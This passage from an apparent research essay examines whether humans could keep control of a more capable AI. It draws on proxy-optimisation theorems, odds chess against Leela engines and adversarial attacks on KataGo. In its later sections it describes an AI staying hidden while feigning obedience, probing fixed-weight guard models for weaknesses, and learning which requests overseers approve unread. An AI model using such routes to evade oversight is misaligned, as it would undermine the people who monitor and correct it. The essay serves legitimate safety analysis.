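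Marklund and colleagues partly address this with another theorem, which sorts outcomes into groups of equal value. The same formula holds, except that a becomes the chance of bringing about any outcome in a group. They argue this need not help, because similar outcomes may all be attainable or all unattainable.

That seems doubtful for broad groups. Suppose a group contains ten billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is over 99.99%, so the factor 1/a falls from a billion to about one. A vast number of different logs fit the description "the payroll goes out on time", and a capable agent could surely produce one of them. A defender could reply that the designer really wants the payroll to go out on time *without anything else important going wrong*, and that second condition is much harder to specify.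 The disagreement is therefore about how well a proxy generalises from the cases its designer considered, and the theorem does not settle that.

### An illustration with ten familiar outcomes

An example, which is not from the paper, shows how greater ability can make an unchanged objective dangerous. Suppose a proxy correctly scores ten familiar outcomes, the best of which is worth 0.9, but gives random scores between 0 and 1 to unfamiliar outcomes that are worth 0. The agent can bring about any of the ten familiar outcomes or m unfamiliar ones, and it picks the one with the highest score.

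The agent picks the good familiar outcome only if all m random scores are below 0.9, which has probability 0.9^m. The chance that it picks a worthless outcome is therefore 1 − 0.9^m.

| Unfamiliar outcomes available (m) | Chance of picking a worthless one | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.905 | 0.810 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.938 | 0.314 |
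| 50 | over 99% | 0.980 | 0.005 |

Every row has the same objective, and the rows differ only in how many outcomes the agent can bring about. Anyone who watched only the proxy score would think the agent was improving.

The designer could fix this example by giving every unfamiliar outcome a score of 0. The theorem covers every possible proxy, including this cautious one. The fix works here because the ten familiar outcomes are always available. If each were available only one time in a billion, the agent would almost always choose among outcomes with a score of 0, and the proxy would give it no reason to prefer a good one.

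A sensible designer would want the agent to do nothing in that situation, which would preserve roughly the starting value. But an objective that depends only on outcomes cannot directly reward inaction, and the designer cannot describe in advance everything that will happen if the agent does nothing. The theorem's conclusion depends largely on this restriction to outcomes. An objective that also depended on actions could easily reward inaction. Even a consequentialist objective could do so if the record of the outcome included the agent's own commands.

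The example also assumes that the proxy's errors are random, whereas a trained proxy's errors may be rarer or less harmful. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single error can be enough to produce the worst outcome. In its example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. A proxy that is right about the first three but gives the crash a score of 1 will make a strong optimiser choose the crash.

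They also prove that if the state of the world varies continuously, then for any test that allows even a tiny error rate, some catastrophic proxy will pass. They construct this proxy by adding a very narrow spike to the true values at the worst state. Cross and colleagues point out that such a proxy is not very natural, and that their result doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. Marklund and colleagues' theorem concerns the average case, but it relies on the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes, or groups of outcomes, are independent.

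### Goldilocks' law

In the illustration, the agent does well when it can bring about only familiar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits a designer can convey, some proxy within that limit, combined with some level of "optimisation pressure", produces a better average result than the starting value. The result requires only that the best policies chosen in ignorance sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

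The agent begins with a random choice among those policies and incurs a penalty for departing from it. Optimisation pressure is the weight of the proxy score relative to the penalty. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus a lot of random noise. Weak pressure makes good policies slightly more likely on average, because the noise affects good and bad policies equally. Strong pressure mostly selects policies whose scores happen to include a lot of favourable noise.

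The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but it doesn't show how to find them, and the improvement may be tiny. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning or stop the training early. However, an agent held back in this way may also miss very good results.

Marklund and colleagues describe Goldilocks' law as a result about limiting capability, but the restricted agent in their model still knows the environment perfectly. The penalty only limits how far it departs from its default behaviour. An agent could therefore be far better at planning than people and still do well with a poor proxy, if its designers could limit how strongly it optimises that proxy. Cross and colleagues suggest one such design, called a quantilizer, which chooses at random from the top fraction of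 actions instead of always taking the best one.

The main theorem, by contrast, requires full optimisation, and it is unclear how well this describes current systems. Developers often stop training a system early and then deploy it without further learning. Marklund and colleagues say that such a system is not explicitly maximising a consequentialist objective once deployed, although some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave it to future work to establish when these systems are safe.

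### If people can revise the objective

In the theorem, the designer specifies the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues call this "clearly not optimal". People could correct the agent as they watch it work, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could learn people's preferences from its surroundings. They have not proved when these methods would prevent a catastrophe, and they name this as one of the most important open questions.

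The illustration gives a rough idea of how many failures revision would require. With 50 unfamiliar outcomes, an average of five have scores above 0.9. Suppose that each time the agent picks a worthless outcome, people correct its score to 0 and let the agent try again. The agent will settle on the outcome worth 0.9 after about five failures. With a million unfamiliar outcomes, it would take about 100,000 failures. Revision is therefore practical if failures do little harm and each correction also rules out many similar outcomes. It fails if an early mistake leaves people unable to make the next correction.

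An earlier paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), proves that revising an agent's objective can work in a simpler model. The agent in this model improves some of the things people value by taking resources away from other things they value. For example, the designers of a system that recommends online content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but give the system only the first two as its objective. Total value rises at first, then falls as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being. Under the paper's conditions, any fixed objective that leaves out something people value eventually makes them worse off than when they started.

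The result changes if people can replace the objective at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can then secure steady improvement by setting each new objective to the things they care about most at the time, until these matter no more than the next most important thing. This requires an agent that does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not hinder the revisions.

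The last two requirements are close to the definition of control. An imperfect proxy is much less dangerous if people can judge the results in time and change the goal. Marklund and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to think that a better planner would stop them from doing so, because the model contains no overseers for it to resist or deceive. Inferring active loss of control from bad outcomes requires a further argument, such as Cohen's, that an agent would protect its source of reward.

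Of the six conditions for active loss of control, the theorem mainly supports conflict, because it gives a reason to expect a capable agent to prefer outcomes that people would hate. It also supports headroom in one respect, since a wider choice of outcomes lets the agent keep raising its proxy score. The model assumes that the agent can bring about disastrous outcomes, so it presupposes reach and resources. It does not address equalisers or late detection, because it includes nobody watching the agent.

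### An impossibility result that does not depend on planning

Another mathematical argument appears to show directly that people could not control a superintelligent machine. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) bases this argument on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program.

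Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program would harm people. For any program T that is isolated from the outside world, we could write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program would harm people if and only if T finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any program T finishes, which Turing proved impossible, so no such checker can exist.

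The proof assumes only that the machine can run any program and can take some harmful action, so it does not depend on how well the machine plans. An ordinary laptop connected to an industrial press meets both requirements, and people control such machines every day. Alfonseca and colleagues note that a related result, Rice's theorem, also makes it impossible to decide in general whether a program is superintelligent.

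Their definition of containment is also stricter than most people need. It requires a controller to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. An operator who blocks every program not proved safe would prevent the harm but not meet the definition, because some blocked programs would be harmless. Engineers can also choose to build a program whose safety they can prove, as they already do with restricted types of program, such as those that schedule trains.

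Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would make a superintelligent machine useless for problems like epidemics and climate change, because solving them would require running general programs and taking in information about the whole world. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering that does not follow from their theorem. After the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge pointed out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on making future AI systems safe.

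## Chess engines that start with missing pieces

Marklund and colleagues' theorem doesn't include anyone who resists the agent. Chess does include an opponent. In games at odds, the stronger side starts without a knight, a rook or a queen, so the results show how large a handicap a planning advantage can overcome. We learn little from ordinary games against a top engine, because both sides start with the same pieces and the better planner wins.

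### What an Elo rating predicts

For a rating difference of d, the Elo formula is easiest to read as a ratio between the points each player can expect:

stronger player's points : weaker player's points = 10^(d/400) : 1

Every 400 rating points therefore multiply the ratio by ten. After a game, each player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant, commonly 20. With K at 20, a player gains 10 points for beating an equal and about 2 for beating someone rated 400 points lower.

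The formula also works in reverse. If a player scores a fraction s of the points against opponents with an average rating of R, the player's performance rating is

R + 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

This makes it possible to rate an engine that is missing a rook, by looking at how it scores against people with known ratings.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, applied the formula to a game against Stockfish 14 on equal terms. The blogger was rated about 1100 and the engine 3549, so d is 2449 and the blogger's expected score is about 1 in 1.3 million. The formula is crude for such large differences, and titotal thought the real chance was probably much lower, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

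### An amateur with an extra queen

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. He thought the details of such a fight did not matter, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". To test this, titotal played the chess engine Stockfish at its highest level on Lichess, a free chess website, with some of Stockfish's pieces removed.

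The table uses the conventional piece values of 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The values in the last column come from applying the Elo formula to the win rates. The original post gives similar estimates.

| Stockfish starts without | Material, player to engine | titotal's win rate | Rating needed to do as well with equal pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 39 to 34 | about 2% | about 2870 |
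| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | about 50% | about 3550 |
| A queen | 39 to 30 | about 90% | about 3930 |

An extra queen was therefore worth about 2,800 rating points to this player. The samples are small: ten games with the queen, four with the bishops and about fifty with the rook.

Starting without two bishops handicapped the engine far more than starting without a rook, although two bishops are worth only one point more. According to the post, this is because a rook sits in the corner during the opening. Until the opponent's extra rook comes into play, the engine is in effect fighting an equal force, and by then the engine has usually won back most of the material. People's advantages over an AI agent could similarly help less if they take a long time to use.

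Handicaps are also worth more to better players. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster quoted in the post, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Weak players soon lose a piece by mistake, so starting with an extra one hardly matters.

From these games, titotal concluded that a large enough advantage in resources will defeat any planner, however intelligent. People might have such an advantage if they discovered a hostile AI early, because they would control the world's armed forces while the AI still relied on people for electricity and servers. A less capable AI that cooperated with people might also help them defeat a more capable one that did not.

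In chess, a large enough material disadvantage certainly prevents even a better planner from winning, since a lone king cannot checkmate anyone. It is harder to determine how large the disadvantage has to be, and Stockfish turned out to be unreliable for estimating this.

### Stockfish expected perfect replies

Readers discussed the experiment on LessWrong, under the title *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, and several objected to the choice of engine. Stockfish searches for the move that works best against an opponent as good as itself. When it is losing, it delays checkmate rather than setting traps, because such an opponent would see through them. One reader had noticed this when practising endgames. Stockfish moved its king away to delay checkmate as long as possible, which left the king too far away to help with the defence, and the reader won easily.

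Another commenter compared Stockfish to an AI that wants a laboratory to make something dangerous but never sends the instructions, because it assumes the staff are as intelligent as it is and would understand what they were making.

Strong human players are better than these engines at playing with missing pieces. Commenters mentioned that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura reached an online rating of 2500 while deliberately giving away his queen in every game. Another player, Aman Hambleton, reached 2100 in a similar way, by complicating the position, refusing exchanges and letting his opponents run short of time.

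Another problem, according to Gwern, is that developers don't train engines on games that begin with a piece missing. On both accounts, an engine designed for odds games should do much better than Stockfish did.

### Training an engine on human mistakes

Volunteers have since built such engines from Leela Chess Zero, a free program based on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. They began with a setting called "contempt", which makes Leela expect weaker replies. Even this early version would have been too strong for titotal. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from early 2024, reports that the bot that plays without a queen performed at about 1800 in Lichess "rapid" games (roughly ten minutes or more per player). titotal's rapid rating there was 1600, which implies an expected score of about 24% against this bot, compared with 90% against Stockfish.

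The volunteers later trained neural networks specifically for odds games. Kaufman and other contributors to the discussion *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* explain the method. A version of Leela that is missing a piece plays between 100,000 and 500,000 games against a network that imitates human players. The two never swap sides, so the new network learns how to play well with the handicap and how people tend to play without it.

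Changing how the engine searches improved it further. Leela explores a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, gradually concentrating on the moves that turn out best for whoever is to move. The longer it searches, the more it assumes that its opponent will find the right reply. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) introduced a method in which the engine keeps improving its own moves throughout the search but stops refining the opponent's after a small number of visits. It then assumes that the opponent will choose each reply as often as the search did during those visits.

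Suppose a trap gains the equivalent of three pawns if the opponent makes the natural reply, but loses the equivalent of one pawn if the opponent finds the correct one. A long ordinary search finds the correct reply and values the trap at −1. If the brief search picks the natural reply 70% of the time, the new method values the trap at 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8, so the engine sets the trap.

To compare the methods, Joshi had the engine play without its queen against a fixed opponent:

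| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with a fallible opponent assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, looking at 25 times as many positions eventually made the engine worse. This makes sense in a lost position, where every plan fails against perfect replies and a long enough search will reveal that. When the engine assumed a fallible opponent, the same extra search raised its win rate from 58% to 82%. Opponent modelling therefore increases the value of a planning advantage, because it lets the planner make good use of the extra search. The percentages apply to a single opponent, but the method also added about 150 Elo points to the bots' results against people online.

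KataGo, a program for the board game Go, learned a more general version of this skill. Its main developer said in the LessWrong discussion that in some training games, one side could search up to eight times as much as the other, and both sides were given this information. The stronger side learned to seek positions where the weaker side was likely to make mistakes, while the weaker side learned to keep the game simple. Since the same network played both sides, any specific trick soon stopped working.

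### Results against masters and grandmasters

Before Leela, the engine Komodo played three matches against grandmasters without one of its knights, and it won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. In 2024 the first specialised Leela network played 18 games under the same handicap against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move for each side. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that Leela won 14, drew 2 and lost 2.

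In May 2025 Nakamura, then the world's second-ranked player, lost 14–2 to LeelaKnightOdds with an extra knight. He won the first game, drew two and lost thirteen, and each player had three minutes plus two seconds per move. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025), in the *Spectator*'s chess column, also covered the result. Nakamura's score was good by the standards of his peers. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that other players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

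Nakamura then played with an extra rook, which he expected to make more of a difference. He lost again, 9.5 to 4.5, as Kaufman (2025) describes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He drew a match of still faster games in which he had an extra queen.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a stricter test held in November 2025. The engine played 31 games, starting each without a rook, against players rated between 1900 and 2463. The players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and the organisers offered them prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer, often playing many games at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 points out of 31. The average opponent was rated 2166, so Leela's performance rating was 2166 + 400 × log₁₀(22/9) = 2321, roughly the level of a master. The true figure may be higher, because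 most of the players were young and probably underrated.

No human won a game with an accuracy below 97%, and some lost with accuracies as high as 90–92%. Lichess calculates accuracy by using Stockfish to judge how much each move harmed the player's position. This suggests that a few errors are enough to lose the advantage of an extra rook. The result is partly circular, though, because a player who starts with a winning position and keeps it will nearly always have a high accuracy.

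In March 2026 the team offered $300 to the first titled player to beat another of its bots over 30 consecutive games. This bot starts without its queen, and its opponent starts without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so the organisers added a second per move to the original three minutes. Several grandmasters still failed, but Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, eventually won by 20 points to 14 despite a losing score on his first day. The runner-up lost by 32 to 25, and nobody else came close. The team then announced a similar challenge in which the bot starts without either knight.

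These results don't refute titotal's general conclusion. A queen is still a decisive advantage against perfect play, so the engine can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. But by the end of 2025, a person needed to be almost as strong as an international master to break even in blitz with an extra queen. An amateur rated 1100 had easily exploited the same handicap against Stockfish, a program no less superhuman at ordinary chess. So people cannot learn whether a restriction will hold against a skilled planner by testing it on one that doesn't try to exploit their mistakes.

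### More time and fewer pieces help the weaker planner

Christopher Whittington, who has programmed chess engines since 1980, objected in a forum exchange with Kaufman that blitz proves nothing because people overlook simple things when they are in a hurry (Whittington, 2026, *Queen for Knight challenge*). He wanted games of at least half an hour. Kaufman accepted that the bot's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but said that strong players are hard to recruit for them and that undetectable cheating becomes easier.

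The existing results support Whittington's point about time. In early 2024, when the bot that plays without a knight still relied on contempt alone, Leela Chess Zero estimated its performance at 2630 in rapid games and 2700 in blitz. With one minute each plus one second per move, it won 178 games, drew 2 and lost none. For games without a rook, the difference between blitz and slow "classical" chess is much larger:

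| Format | Average opponent | Wins, draws and losses for the engine | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz, 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| Classical, 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

The gap is about 600 points. According to Leela Chess Zero, the quality of human play usually differs by around 500 points between these speeds, so only a small part of the gap is specific to odds games. The comparison involves different players, but more time clearly helps the human, who can check whether an attractive move is a trap. Kaufman estimates that in classical games, a player rated about 2400 would score 50% with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 would score 50% with an extra knight.

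For people overseeing an AI agent, the equivalent of a longer game would be a rule that the agent must wait while someone checks its proposals. The rules of chess make even the fastest engine wait for its opponent to move. One LessWrong commenter objected that outside chess, a fast agent could make a thousand moves for every one of ours. Extra time therefore helps overseers only if they can make the agent wait.

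Exchanging pieces also helps the weaker planner. titotal's strategy was to avoid serious blunders and trade at every opportunity. With an extra queen, the player begins with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides have lost all their bishops and knights, the score is 27 against 18, a lead of 50%. The engine also has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

A good handicapped player avoids exchanges for the same reasons. As Kaufman puts it, being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. In Jerusalem, Leela kept positions so complicated that players with a winning advantage eventually overlooked something. In the five games it lost, its opponents managed to simplify. In the queen-for-knight challenge, it often aimed for blocked positions where the opponent could make progress only by giving back material, and beating it took more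 than 70 moves on average.

In terms of the six conditions, each exchange reduces headroom: with fewer possible plans, being better at choosing among them helps less. Cohen's sealed enclosure has a similar effect because the agent can do little except display text. But people also lose whatever useful things the agent could have done with more freedom, a drawback that a chess player who is already winning doesn't face when exchanging pieces.

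### What chess leaves out

The odds games mainly concern the resources condition, and they give each side some support. A large enough handicap defeats a better planner, but the handicap needed can grow quickly as the planner gets better at predicting mistakes. Leela probably hasn't reached the limit of such prediction, because its networks learned from human play in general. An agent that worked with the same overseers every day could learn their individual weaknesses.

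The games provide no evidence about whether an AI agent and its overseers would come into conflict, because the rules of chess make the players opponents. The rules also ban outside help. A player with an extra rook and a copy of Stockfish would almost certainly beat Leela, which is why the organisers took precautions against cheating. Overseers of an AI agent can use help from other AI systems, although they would need to be able to trust it. A chess player also cannot win by switching the opponent off. These two restrictions make the weaker side's position look worse than it may be for overseers of an AI agent.

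In other respects, the comparison overstates the weaker side's chances. Both chess players can see the whole board and know every legal move, whereas an AI agent might act out of sight or in ways that nobody had considered. (A later case describes agents that broke the rules of a game they were meant to win.) A chess player is one person with one aim, while humanity consists of many groups that an agent could deceive or turn against one another. Chess players can also try again, but people who permanently lost control of an AI agent could not. titotal needed about fifty games to win once with an extra rook, and Xiong said that long practice against the queen-odds bots had helped him.

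Some commenters thought that intelligence matters more when more actions are possible, so even a small advantage would be decisive in the real world. Others replied that real actions have very uncertain outcomes, so a better planner might win on average over a long period yet lose any particular struggle. An agent also cannot work out facts that people have hidden from it, such as the positions of nuclear submarines, by thought alone. titotal nevertheless lists secret information among the features of the real world that favour the more intelligent side, along with new technology and betrayal. Chess provides no evidence on this point, because nothing on the board is hidden. Game engines can also have surprising weaknesses. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows that Stockfish misjudges some blocked positions that a beginner would recognise as draws.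 A strong amateur beat a superhuman Go program by exploiting a much more damaging flaw.

Nobody knows what handicap an AI agent would face in practice, or how to express it in pieces. The original post says that a "queen advantage" over a hostile AI would have to mean far more than having 30% more people, since generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered. People do start with a much larger advantage than that, because they hold almost all the world's money, weapons and legal authority. But they could fail to use these effectively, as in the example of the idle rook.

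AI control is a proposal to confine capable AI systems and make them work on safety research, and it relies on the confinement as a handicap. Odds games resemble this on a tiny scale, and they are good evidence against the assumption that structural advantages always beat intelligence. They are less relevant to the dispute between supporters of AI control and its critics in the field. Many of those critics largely agree with supporters about whether an AI of roughly human ability could escape, but doubt that the confined systems would work out how to make their more capable successors safe.

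The commenters' most serious objection was that a weaker side with superior planning would not start an open fight. It would cooperate, look for allies, gather resources quietly and wait. A person in that position would do the same, so anyone who imagines a hostile AI fighting the world's armies while it still depends on their electricity is assuming that it plans worse than we do. Defeating it with superior resources depends on noticing it early, and the better planner may also be better at avoiding detection. Hiding would still handicap the AI, because it would have to spend most of its time doing what people ask in order to look obedient. Chess games can't measure that handicap because the players know from the start that they are opponents.

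## How a strong amateur beat a superhuman Go program

Engines overcame large handicaps in odds chess by exploiting human mistakes, but people have also exploited the mistakes of a Go program that plays far better than any of them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked version of KataGo, then the best publicly available Go program. He had no computer help during the games, but he used a trick that another AI system had found.

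Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The stones never move. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo uses a neural network to assign a probability to each possible next move and estimate the chance of winning from any position. These numbers guide a tree search like Leela's, and the program usually plays the move it has explored most. The network learned from tens of millions of games that KataGo played against itself.

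The program gets stronger as it examines more positions per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the network alone plays like a weak professional, and that the program overtakes the best humans at around a hundred positions per move.

Search can correct the network's errors only if it looks far enough ahead. Suppose KataGo is about to lose a huge group, but the network puts its chance of winning from that position at 99%. The search will favour that position until some branch of the tree is long enough to include the capture.

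### Training a weak opponent to win

To find such errors, Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games. When the adversary searched, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, a very direct form of opponent modelling. It began by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its results improved.

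The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search could rate its position as so clearly winning that it passed while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. They then trained a new adversary, which exploited a different weakness.

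This weakness concerns groups that form a ring. The adversary first places a few stones that look lost, and KataGo surrounds them with stones that join into a closed loop. Over many moves, the adversary surrounds the loop from outside, fills the remaining empty points next to it, and captures the whole ring, which is usually enough to win the game. For most of this time KataGo could easily save the ring, for example by capturing the stones inside it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% and often collapses only one move before the capture.

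| Positions KataGo examines per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but it still loses most games against the adversary when it examines ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five board positions from games KataGo had lost, each at its last chance to escape, and let it examine a billion positions. It chose a losing move in all five. The adversary had partly adapted to deeper search by setting longer traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with ten million positions, the capture came about eight moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with six against a version that searched much less.

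The adversary ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, and one of the researchers, a novice, beat it. So a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every professional. An Elo rating cannot represent these results because it puts all players on a single scale.

KataGo is superior on average against the opponents it usually meets, but not in the worst case, against the opponent that suits it least. Average results can hide this difference almost completely. Suppose a program wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents but only 3% against people who know a certain trick. If one opponent in a thousand knows the trick, the program still wins 99.8% of its games overall.

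### Winning by hand

Pelrine studied the adversary's games until he could carry out the plan himself. His 14 wins came against the strongest program then available on the server. He also won after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. KataGo had that advantage and played better on average, but it still lost because the extra stones did not correct its judgement of rings. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each examined 100,000 positions per move.

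Pelrine's results show that a person can learn a general way to exploit the weakness, which doesn't depend on one unusual sequence of moves. People had played against KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Finding it took about a million training games and 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

### Attempts to repair the program

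KataGo's main developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of the program's training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against a repaired version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was Wu's, which by then had been running for over a year. The second alternated for nine rounds between training a new adversary and training KataGo against it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods, might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones.

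| Defended program | New attack's win rate (positions examined per move) | Computing power to train the attack, relative to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| The same version, against a new trick without rings | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% |
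| The same version, against a separately trained attack | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The last percentage is so high because the transformer had relatively little training. It still played at about the level of the best humans, and Pelrine beat it by hand too. In one position that Black was winning, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 2%, which was about right. Longer training made the transformer stronger at ordinary Go but more vulnerable to the original adversary.

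The defences made attacks harder. Some of the new attacks failed once the program searched more deeply, and Tseng and colleagues didn't test the larger KataGo networks that began to appear in May 2024. But an amateur can defend against all these attacks almost every time. A person who took over from KataGo at the right moment would therefore save the game, despite being much worse at Go, but it is difficult to know when to take over.

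A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* wondered whether KataGo had just one or two bugs that training could remove, or endlessly many. The later results fall in between. Every defended version lost to a new attack, but most of the attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea, which a human beginner learns quickly.

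Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. Defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing power, so whoever moves last has the advantage. The same cycle occurs in robotics. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI agents took turns revising attacks on a humanoid robot and defences for it. When the defence put a speed limit on the robot's reported progress, a later attack faked progress just below the limit. The defences rescued 11 of 90 runs with attacks that had worked on the undefended robot.

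### Could overseers do the same to an AI agent?

The Go results are good evidence against one inference in the argument for loss of control. Even when one side has an enormous planning advantage, the weaker side may have a way to overcome it. Here, a person did so by learning from another AI system.

Overseers would have one advantage over the Go researchers. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but did not let the adversary use its internal weights. The developer of an AI agent has the weights and can run as many copies as its hardware allows. It could use those copies to find situations in which the agent reliably fails, and save the findings for an emergency. Newer methods may also reduce the computation this search requires. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one that searches directly for situations in which a game-playing agent does badly,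 without training an opponent first.

A real contest for control might allow only one attempt, while the adversary needed about a million games. Pelrine also needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of the later ring attacks, although another worked on his third try. Practising beforehand, as Pelrine did, makes this less of a problem, unless the practice copy differs from the real opponent. Against Leela Zero, which it had never played, the adversary won only 8 of 132 games, or 6%. At that rate it would need eleven games for a roughly even chance of winning at least once. An agent that keeps learning after deployment would gradually diverge from the laboratory copy.

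Practice also has to resemble the real contest. A game of Go is the same whether or not it counts, but an AI agent might behave differently if it recognised a test, which is why Cohen and his co-authors distrust safety tests. No one can very realistically simulate a struggle over a company's computers, staff and bank accounts a million times. KataGo also had to keep playing whatever its opponent did, while an agent that suspected a trap could avoid it.

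People have blind spots too, and a better planner may find them first. The chess bots that start without a queen learned common human mistakes from human games. An AI system that talks to millions of people could learn which requests they approve without reading and which excuses they accept. People are similar enough that what works on one will often work on another, so the system could apply what it learns to its overseers even though it cannot copy them and practise on the copies.

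A person who had lost several games to the same trick would start looking for it, but the copy of KataGo that Pelrine played could not learn this way because its network stayed the same from game to game. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an attacker is still probing it. A general AI agent that remembered its past failures might already have some of this protection, so it would probably be harder to exploit repeatedly than KataGo was.

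The AI systems that overseers use as guards may be more like KataGo. If a guard's weights are fixed, an agent that can obtain a copy, or can test the guard many times without consequences, can search for weaknesses as the Go researchers did. It doesn't need to be better than the guard at most things. Limiting how often an agent can probe its guard, and occasionally replacing the guard, would therefore be worth some inconvenience.

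### Weaknesses built in on purpose

Two years before the KataGo attack, *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) proposed that even a superintelligent system could have a flaw in its reasoning that makes it choose badly in rare situations. To count as an Achilles heel, the flaw must be one that designers can introduce, and it must persist, cause failures in those situations, and do little harm elsewhere. KataGo's weakness with rings fits this description fairly well, except that nobody introduced it on purpose. It is also an error of evaluation, whereas Casper is concerned with errors in how an agent makes decisions.

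One of his examples is a game against an accurate predictor. The predictor puts a $1 loss in the box it expects the agent to choose and a $3 prize in another box. Suppose the agent treats the contents as fixed and thinks either arrangement is equally likely. It values each box at 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $1, so it agrees to play. It then loses $1 every time, because the predictor foresees its choice. An agent that reasoned like this could be excellent at ordinary tasks, where nobody is predicting its decisions to exploit them.

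Overseers might use such a flaw to drain a hostile agent's resources. Casper also considers teaching an agent to believe that it is probably in a simulation whose operators will switch it off if it misbehaves. That belief could fade if nobody ever intervened.

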